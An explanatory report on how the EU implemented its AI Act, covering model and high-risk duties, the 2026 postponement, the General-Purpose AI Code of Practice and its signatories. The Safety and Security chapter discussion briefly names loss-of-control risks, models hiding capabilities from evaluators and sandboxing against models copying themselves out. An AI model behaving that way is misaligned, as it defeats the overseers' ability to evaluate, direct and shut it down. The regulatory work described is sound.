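# How fast the EU put its AI Act into effect for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems

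## The two sets of duties and their original timetable

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, because it is a regulation, binds companies directly in every member state. It applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It does not cover military, defence or national-security uses, or research before a product's release. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed part of it.

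The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the law in April 2021 as a set of rules about uses of AI. The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. The next covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, which are legal but carry heavy duties. Chatbots and deepfakes carry disclosure duties, and most other AI carries no new duties. The level depends mainly on what the supplier intends the software to be used for.

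A large language model fits this scheme badly. The Act calls it a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Its developer has no single purpose to declare, since one customer will use it to translate menus and another to rank job applicants. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Parliament added a separate chapter for such models during the negotiations. The finished law classifies systems by the risk of their use and models by their capabilities. The two institutions reached a deal on 9 December 2023, according to the chronology at European Sources Online, and the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

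For example, a developer might train a large language model, a software firm might use it to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a bank might buy the tool to help it hire. The developer is then the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the software firm is the provider of an AI system, and the bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its professional work. (The European Commission gives a similar example in its questions and answers on the Act.) The software firm may well fine-tune the model on recruitment data, but this does not normally make it a model provider. Under guidelines summarised in the Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on that role only in exceptional cases.

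### Duties on the model

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the amended Act, lists four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation of the model, including how the developer trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. In the example, the software firm is the recipient.
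- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining.
- Publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models.

The first two duties do not apply to models that are released under a free and open-source licence and whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless those models pose systemic risk.

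The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The Commission's examples include help with chemical or biological attacks, large cyberattacks and models that escape human control. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it in advance. The developer must notify the Commission once it knows that its model will exceed the threshold.

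Article 53 mostly concerns paperwork. The duties that address a model's possible effects on the world are in Article 55 and apply only to models with systemic risk. According to the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, the provider must evaluate the model using standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must also report serious incidents and secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article does not specify which protocols count or how much mitigation is enough. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies much of that detail.

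### Duties on the CV-screening tool

An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I lists EU product laws on things like medical devices and lifts. AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessor's check before sale. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, among them education, credit, policing and employment. The employment uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

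Article 6 exempts Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Software that only converts CVs to a common format might qualify. The ranking tool almost certainly does not, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and evaluating applicants from their personal data is close to the definition of profiling. A firm that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

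The core requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the wording of Articles 9 and 10 with the 2026 changes marked.

- Article 9 requires risk management over the system's whole life. The software firm must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the tool against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand, and reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable".
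- Article 10 covers data. Training and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, and the firm must look for biases and correct them. Past hiring decisions by an employer that mostly hired men would be an obvious problem here.
- Articles 11 and 12 require technical documentation and automatic logs.
- Article 13 requires instructions that let the bank understand what the tool can and cannot do.
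- Article 14 requires a design that allows human oversight.
- Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for meeting these duties, scaled to the firm's size. Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets the requirements through a conformity assessment under Article 43. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can need a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated, so the software firm assesses its own CV tool. For AI in a medical device, the assessment is part of the procedure that medical-device law already requires. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification and register the system in a public EU database.

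The bank must also follow the instructions, monitor how the tool performs, act on risks and serious incidents, and put a competent person in charge of oversight. It must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, and an applicant rejected with the tool's help can ask for an explanation. Before using the tool on existing staff, the bank would have to inform them and their representatives. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. An ordinary bank must make that assessment for software that scores borrowers, but probably not for software that sorts CVs.

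The two sets of duties meet when the software firm buys access to the model. The firm cannot document or test its tool properly without knowing something about the model. Article 53 gives it a right to basic information, and Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. The software firm is still responsible for the tool.

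### Who supervises whom

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office, which the Act defines as a function of the Commission. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. Each member state must name a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market, and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the notified bodies. The Act calls both "national competent authorities".

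So the developer answers to EU authorities for the model, while the software firm and the bank answer to national authorities for the CV tool. The European Union's amending regulation makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of a system when the same company, or another company in its group, provides both the system and the model beneath it. The AI Office would therefore supervise a CV tool that the developer built on its own model and sold, but a bank that bought the tool would still answer to its national authority. The regulation also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI related to products under Annex I, critical infrastructure and the courts.

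### How the detail gets filled in

The AI Act deliberately uses terms such as "acceptable" risk, "sufficiently representative" data and the "state of the art", which are too general for an engineer to follow as instructions. The European Ombudsman explains that since 1985, the EU's "New Approach" to product law has limited legislation to essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. Legislators decide what a product must achieve, and technical committees work out how. This means lawmakers don't have to write test methods into statute, but a law can be finished before anyone knows what compliance involves.

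Harmonised standards are the main way of setting out the detailed requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission sends a request to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, stating which legal requirements the standard should cover, and they draft and adopt it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials attend as counsellors and observers but do not write the text, and the finished standard includes an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements. The Commission then assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

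Citation gives a standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*), the law presumes that a system or model meeting a cited standard also meets the legal requirements which that standard covers. If a cited standard on data told the software firm how to test whether its CVs were representative, the firm could follow it, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why. Standards remain voluntary, and the firm may prove compliance some other way. For some manufacturers under Annex I, standards also affect whether they need an outside assessor. Where product law lets a manufacturer skip the assessor because it has used harmonised standards, it keeps that option only if standards or common specifications also cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

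Common specifications are fallback technical rules that the Commission itself adopts by implementing act, a binding measure that it passes under the control of a committee of member states. The European Commission's *Article 41* allows them only if the Commission has requested a standard and the request has failed, for example through refusal, a missed deadline or a result that neglects fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the matter and none expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard covering the same ground.

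A code of practice under Article 56 is weaker than a harmonised standard. Model providers can voluntarily use a code to demonstrate that they meet their duties until a harmonised standard exists. Article 53 lets them "rely on" it, but the European Union's amending regulation states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The regulation cites their limited legal effect as the reason for removing the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. A developer that declines to follow the code has to show the Commission other adequate means of compliance.

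As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing. Common specifications also require a prior request, so model developers currently have no route to the presumption of conformity. The EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems largely because the legally stronger instruments were missing, but the duties on models took effect with only the weaker one in place.

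### The timetable, as planned and as it turned out

Each duty in the AI Act has an application date, from which it legally binds companies, and an enforcement date, from which an authority can investigate breaches and fine the company responsible. For high-risk systems the two dates are the same, because the chapters on market surveillance and penalties start to apply no later than the duties do.

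The legislators made the duties for general-purpose models apply a year before the Commission could enforce them. The 2024 wording, available as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but applied the model chapter from 2 August 2025. Most of the chapter on penalties also applied from the earlier date, "with the exception of Article 101", which gives the Commission the power to fine model providers. That power and the section on investigating providers kept the general date. According to the European Commission, from that date it can demand information and access to a model, require measures against risks, have a model restricted or withdrawn, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

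| Duties | Application date set in 2024 | Application date now | Enforcement date set in 2024 | Enforcement date now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans on AI practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Penalties 2 August 2025; market surveillance 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Model duties, for models released from 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Model duties, for models already on the market | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
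| High-risk duties, Annex III (such as the CV tool) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I (such as AI in medical devices) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Developers whose models were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This extra time was part of the original plan, as Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported in August 2025, so "on schedule" refers to the duties on new models.

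The original timetable allowed more preparation time for high-risk systems than for general-purpose models, so a shorter lead time does not explain the difference. Counted from the Act's entry into force, the model duties were due to apply after 12 months and the Annex III duties after 24. With the postponement, the Annex III duties will apply after 40 months and the Annex I duties after 48.

The postponement took effect only six days before the Annex III duties would have applied. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Until then, a company selling a CV tool had to prepare for the original deadline, even though it had good reason to expect a postponement.

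The new date also changes which systems the rules will cover. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The amending regulation clarifies that one lawful sale exempts every later unit of the same type and model. If the software firm first sells its CV tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it can keep selling it without meeting Articles 9 to 15. Under the 2024 timetable, the same tool would have had to comply from its first day on sale. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

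### What it means for a rule to be administrable

The rows of the table differ in administrability, which is how far public bodies can specify, supervise and enforce a rule on time with the staff, knowledge and institutions they have. We can ask about each of these three tasks, both for the duties on models and for those on high-risk systems.

Someone has to specify the rule by turning the legal phrase into something a company can do and an inspector can check, early enough for companies to act on it. This means a usable test of representative data or acceptable risk for the CV tool, and agreement on what a serious evaluation consists of for the language model.

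Supervising either set of duties requires an authority with a legal mandate and staff who understand the technology. The duties for general-purpose models need one such authority, while the high-risk duties need at least one in every member state and, for some products, notified bodies as well.

For a duty to be enforceable on the date set in the law, the authority must by then be able to obtain information, reach a decision and impose a penalty that withstands challenge. Having these powers is less of an achievement than using them, and years can pass between the two.

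"On time" here means by the dates in the 2024 text, since otherwise a legislature could avoid ever being late by moving the deadline. The duties on the CV tool therefore count as late even if they begin on 2 December 2027, as now planned.

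## How the duties on models were turned into a code of practice

Articles 53 and 55 leave open much of what a model developer has to do, and Article 56 gave the AI Office the job of organising a code of practice to supply the detail. The AI Office and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) had to ensure that the code covered at least the duties on general-purpose models, including the extra ones for systemic risk, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). The AI Office could invite developers to follow the code but could not oblige them to.

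The legislators set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, three months before the duties applied. Under *Article 56*, the Commission could write common rules for Articles 53 and 55 by implementing act if a code could not be ready by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate. The article made this optional, but in its call for participants the European Commission (2024) promised that it "will provide common rules" if the code proved inadequate. Developers who disliked the drafts therefore had to weigh them against binding rules written by officials. A late failure would also have hurt the Commission, because the duties would have begun without detailed rules.

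### Drafting with a thousand participants

The AI Office convened the process, and independent experts wrote the code. The office called for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. A parallel consultation drew more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a progress page from March 2025. The office chose independent experts from among the applicants to chair and vice-chair four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Thirteen experts wrote the final version with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

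In each round the chairs published a draft, took comments in meetings and in writing, and revised it. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission held these under Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. It promised all participants high-level minutes.

| Step | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Opening meeting | September 2024 | 30 September 2024 |
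| First draft | Week of 4 November 2024 | 14 November 2024 |
| Second draft | No date announced at the start | 19 December 2024 |
| Third draft | Week of 17 February 2025 | 11 March 2025 |
| Final Code of Practice | April 2025, later 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| Guidelines on who the duties cover | "In due time" | 18 July 2025 |
| Template for training-data summaries | Second quarter of 2025 | 24 July 2025 |
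| Findings that the Code is adequate | After publication | 1 August 2025 |

Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that the third draft came about three weeks late. The final text missed the statutory deadline by ten weeks, so developers got it 23 days before the duties applied instead of the three months the Act had provided for. The delay was less serious because the Commission could not fine developers until a year after the duties began to apply.

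On 1 August, one day before the duties applied, the Commission published its opinion that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025). The AI Board made its own assessment, and the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* dates both endorsements to the same day. The Commission therefore did not need the fallback.

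### The guidelines and the template

The Code covers how to comply. The Commission dealt with the question of who must comply in separate guidelines, which the Portuguese government's page *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts* dates to 18 July 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) had listed the questions they would probably answer:

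- What counts as a general-purpose model, and when is it on the EU market?
- Who is the provider, and how far do the duties reach a company that fine-tunes someone else's model?
- Which open-source models are exempt?
- How does the Act affect models released before August 2025?

The answers to these questions determine whether a company needs the Code. The software firm with the CV tool, for example, can normally ignore it. If a firm modifies a model so heavily that the firm becomes a provider, the Transparency chapter limits its documentation to the modification. For eight days in July, companies had the finished Code but not the finished guidelines.

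The template for the public summary of training content applies whether or not a developer signs the Code. The AI Office showed participants a preliminary structure for the template and took comments until the end of January 2025. Rightsholders had wanted developers to disclose exactly which works they trained on. When the Code came out, the law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) observed that the Commission had not clearly responded to this demand and had kept to internal copyright policies and public summaries.

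### The Transparency and Copyright chapters

Two of the Code's three chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The first, reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, commits signatories to document each model by the time of release, keep the documentation current and retain old versions until ten years after release. Signatories can document a model by filling in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which recommends, for example, 20 words on the model's architecture and 400 on the training process.

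The level of detail in the form depends on who receives it. The AI Office can obtain the number of parameters and the amount of training compute to two significant figures. National authorities can obtain a range for the parameters and an order of magnitude for the compute. The firm building the CV tool gets the parameter range and nothing on compute. The developer must offer the firm its information without being asked. But it gives authorities theirs only after the AI Office sends a request that states a legal basis and covers only what is strictly necessary.

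The items reserved for authorities include how the developer looked for biases in the training data. This is awkward for a firm that must check its own tool for bias under Article 10. The firm can ask the developer for further information it needs to comply with the Act. The developer should normally answer within 14 days but may protect its trade secrets.

The Copyright chapter is the work of Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and contains five measures:

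- The developer puts its copyright policy in a single document and makes named parts of the organisation responsible for it. The chapter encourages it to publish a summary.
- Its web crawlers do not get round paywalls or similar barriers, and they skip sites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.
- The crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists pages that crawlers should leave alone. They also obey other machine-readable opt-outs if standards bodies have adopted them, or if rightsholders widely use them and EU-level talks have produced general agreement on them.
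- The developer builds in safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces training content and prohibits infringing uses in its terms. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation is enough.
- Rightsholders get a contact point and a way to complain, and the developer deals with complaints within a reasonable time.

The rule on robots.txt refers to a specific published protocol, so an engineer can implement it and an inspector can check it. The rule on other opt-outs depended on talks that had not yet happened, and Paul, Weiss doubted whether developers could technically comply with every protocol that might qualify. The courts interpret copyright law, and Peukert and Castets-Renard state that following the chapter does not amount to complying with that law, so a developer could satisfy the AI Office and still lose a lawsuit.

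### A frontier model under the Safety and Security chapter

The third chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Suppose the developer starts training a successor to its language model and works out that the training will exceed 10^25 operations. It notifies the Commission, and from then on it has deadlines to meet under the chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the chapter's ten commitments.

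Within four weeks of the notification, and at least two weeks before release, the developer must formally approve a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and limit the model's risks. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The developer writes the framework's content, including the "risk tiers" it will use to judge how much risk is acceptable. A tier is mainly a level of capability, and one might begin, for instance, where the model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can do. The developer also describes the protections each tier requires and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

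**Identifying the risks.** The developer must always analyse four risks:

- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The provider must also consider whether the model creates other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or democratic processes. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can take any form, including a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate".

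Model evaluations must be at least state of the art and rigorous enough for others to reproduce. Testers must be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and must minimise the risk that the model hides those abilities. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. In that case, the developer must allow for the added uncertainty.

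The Code also does not require outside evaluation of a "similarly safe or safer" model. A model qualifies if it scores no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks and there is no other reason to expect it to be riskier. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if it was never assessed under the Code, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

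To decide whether to release a model, the developer compares the results with its risk tiers, adding a safety margin for problems such as weak tests or safeguards that users might defeat. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold back or restrict the model, add protections and repeat the assessment. This is the strongest commitment in the chapter, but it also leaves the developer the most discretion, because the chapter gives no figure for acceptable risk. Two companies with equally capable models could set different limits and both follow the Code. The main check is that each must justify its limit to the AI Office, which can request information and evaluate the model, as Latham & Watkins note.

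Under the code of practice, a developer chooses a "Security Goal", the set of attackers from which it intends to protect its model's weights. The set must include insiders and outside groups of the strength described in the glossary, roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The developer must defend against a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one to attack. An appendix lists measures such as encrypting the weights, registering every device that holds a copy, checking employees' backgrounds and running models in sandboxes so that they cannot copy themselves out. The developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Models weaker than one that anybody can already download are exempt from the security commitment.

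**Reporting to the AI Office.** By the day of release, the developer must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. The report contains all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and an outline of how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The Code does not give the AI Office the power to approve models before release.

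After releasing a model, the developer monitors how people use it and gives outside evaluators free access to it. The developer must update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a more capable model is about to replace it. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the case that the model is safe, it must complete a new assessment before putting the change into effect.

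If criminals use the model to break into a company's network, the developer has five days from learning of the model's involvement to send an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. The deadline is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, ten if someone died, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model was responsible. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

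The chapter sets dates, documents and a minimum list of risks, but largely leaves each company to decide the level of safety. Its glossary gives the companies more influence by defining "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best. The "state of the art" has to go beyond that, so the required standard should rise as the field improves. But if all the leading developers neglected some risk, the definition of best practice would not reveal it.

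CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models, while the law firm Paul, Weiss found a lack of clarity about what a framework should contain. Each view fits part of the text. The security appendix is specific enough for an engineer to work from, but the rules on acceptable risk give a company little to measure itself against.

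### What changed between the drafts, and who objected

The drafters added detail in the second draft and then removed much of it. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) covers the drafts up to March 2025, and the law firm Paul, Weiss compares the third draft with the final version.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
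| Key performance indicators | Included | Dropped | None |
| Summary of the copyright policy | Must publish | Encouraged to publish the policy | Encouraged to publish |
| Data obtained from third parties | Due diligence on copyright | Reasonable efforts to check that crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No such duty |
| Piracy sites | Reasonable measures to exclude well-known ones | Reasonable efforts to exclude | Must exclude sites that authorities have recognised |
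| Copied content in outputs | Best efforts to prevent overfitting | Reasonable efforts to prevent memorisation | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards |

The number of safety and security commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final text. Some may have been merged, but the law firm Paul, Weiss found that the drafters had also reduced the obligations themselves and moved towards general principles. With the third draft, the chairs argued that the code needed to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as the technology changes. According to CADE's summary of the Commission's opinion, the Commission accepted the lack of performance indicators because it considered the reporting commitments adequate for the time being.

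Developers won some arguments. Large developers objected to the term "overfitting", which means that a model learns its training examples so closely that it may repeat them. They said the term was vague and that a model needs some overfitting to perform well, and the drafters replaced it with a rule about the copying itself. Industry groups were less successful on outside evaluation. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that some of them considered the third draft's external risk assessments burdensome, but the final text kept outside evaluators.

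Rightsholders got firmer rules on piracy sites and copied output, but lost the check on data from third parties. Under the Code, a developer must respect opt-outs when it runs its own crawler or pays someone to run one. If it acquires a dataset that someone else scraped, the Code no longer requires it to ask whether the scraper respected opt-outs. Copyright law still applies to that data, but rightsholders would have to rely on the courts to enforce it.

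The sharpest political dispute was over which risks developers must assess. Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, about the third draft. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they were alarmed that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". The final text partly addresses this concern by requiring signatories to consider such risks when they compile their list of candidate risks. But a risk stays on the list only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A developer could argue that bias against female job applicants is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, because much weaker models show it too. The Act deals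 with such bias mainly through the duties on high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed.

Complaints continued after publication. The journalist Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. A group of parliamentarians alleged that the Commission had allowed public transparency provisions to be removed at the last minute and risk assessment to be weakened. They also objected that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. Under the final text, a developer publishes summaries of its framework and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The third draft already had a similar limit, so the narrowing began before the last round. One of the parliamentarians,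 Brando Benifei, still credited the group with securing important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and argued that after such concessions developers had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, still considered the Code too prescriptive and beyond the scope of the Act. It welcomed the leaner safety measures but thought the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse, and it asked for more time. Virkkunen replied to such criticism in general terms, saying that stakeholders had helped design the Code and that it matched their needs. The Commission refused to delay the duties. The request for time seems to me the association's strongest point, since companies had waited until July for a text due in May.

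### A code with no standard behind it

No harmonised standard for models had been requested by October 2026, so the Code has to serve in place of one. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, although it lacks their legal effect. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

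The AI Office has narrowed that gap by stating, according to Paul, Weiss, that it would treat signatories who follow the Code as complying with the corresponding duties. This matters a lot to the 21 companies that the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed as full signatories in September 2026, but it is enforcement policy, which is easier to change than a law.

The Code also has to be updated as models change. The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter warned when they delivered it that they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test. They also asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The Commission's opinion provides for updates at least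 every two years, so the first is due by the summer of 2027.

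## Which developers signed the code, and what they did in the first year

The Commission announced the first signatories on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties on models began to apply. Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed in full. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

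The European Commission keeps the current list on its website. Four versions of the page show how it changed:

| Date of the list | Full signatories | Changes since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | First list |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA joined; re-inventa appears in place of Re-AuditIA |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | Eight names gone; AI Studio Delta joined |
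| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

The eight signatories that disappeared between mid-April and 1 August 2026 were Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. The Commission's page gives no reason. None of the eight is known for developing large models, and the AI Office had let "potential future" providers sign, so some may never have had a model that the Code covered. They may also have chosen to leave, since a signatory can withdraw at any time. The drop from 28 to 21 probably matters less than it seems to, because no major developer left.

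### The frontier developers that signed, and those that did not

Six of eight American and European frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, signed all three chapters of the Code. These six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed one chapter and Meta signed none. None of the Commission's lists includes Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek. If these three leading Chinese developers are counted, six of eleven signed in full.

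The Chinese companies have the same legal duties as any other developer if they put models on the EU market. European buyers consider their models. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) included DeepSeek's R1 in a comparison designed to help German public authorities choose a language model. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it has until August 2027 to make that model comply.

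Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would hold back innovation, according to Kroet, and it accused Europe of taking "the wrong path on AI". Google signed, though Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the Act and the Code still risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. He also wrote that the Code's final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals.

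In 2026 Meta signed a separate EU code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which had 266 signatories by 18 November, according to the European Commission. That code covers measures such as watermarks and has nothing comparable to the General-Purpose AI Code's rules on copyright and systemic risk, so Meta seems to object to the content of the General-Purpose AI Code rather than to voluntary codes in general.

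xAI's choice is harder to read. It accepted the chapter with by far the heaviest commitments and turned down the two that apply to every provider. It must now show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

### What a signature is worth

Developers that sign the Code get a recognised way of showing that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promised signatories "streamlined compliance" and enforcement focused on whether they followed the Code. Signing saves paperwork because developers do not have to devise their own method of compliance and persuade the AI Office that it is good enough.

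The European Commission also said that the AI Office would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they did not implement all of them straight away, because the Code was new and some measures, such as the cybersecurity ones, take time to put in place. The office would assume that signatories were acting in good faith and help them.

Signing the code may lower a company's fine if the Commission ever imposes one. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take account of commitments made under a code of practice when it sets a fine. The article does not specify how much those commitments should affect the amount, and a company that signed the code but ignored its commitments would be unlikely to get a reduction.

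Signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, so the AI Office can still conclude that a signatory has broken the law. Developers benefit only from the chapters they sign, so xAI gets no benefits for transparency or copyright because it did not sign those chapters. When the AI Office updates the Code, each signatory will have to decide whether to sign the new version.

A company that does not sign the Code has to report its compliance measures to the AI Office and is expected to explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore still have to compare its measures with the Code's. The Commission also warned that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models, throughout each model's life, because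 the AI Office will know less about their work. This warning was weak at first because the AI Office could not compel anyone to answer until August 2026.

A supplier's signature makes little difference to a firm that builds on its model, such as the maker of the CV-screening tool, because the firm is entitled to the same basic information either way. If the supplier has signed, the firm also knows roughly what form that information will take and how soon to expect it.

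### The Signatory Taskforce

The Code left many questions of interpretation open, and signatories now discuss them with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) describes how the taskforce works. The AI Office chairs it and must call at least one meeting a year. Membership is optional, but most signatories joined. Members exchange views on applying the Code, discuss new research and can comment on draft guidance, though the AI Office still holds its normal public consultations. The taskforce can also gather views from outsiders. The AI Office publishes the membership and a high-level summary of each meeting, leaving out commercially confidential material.

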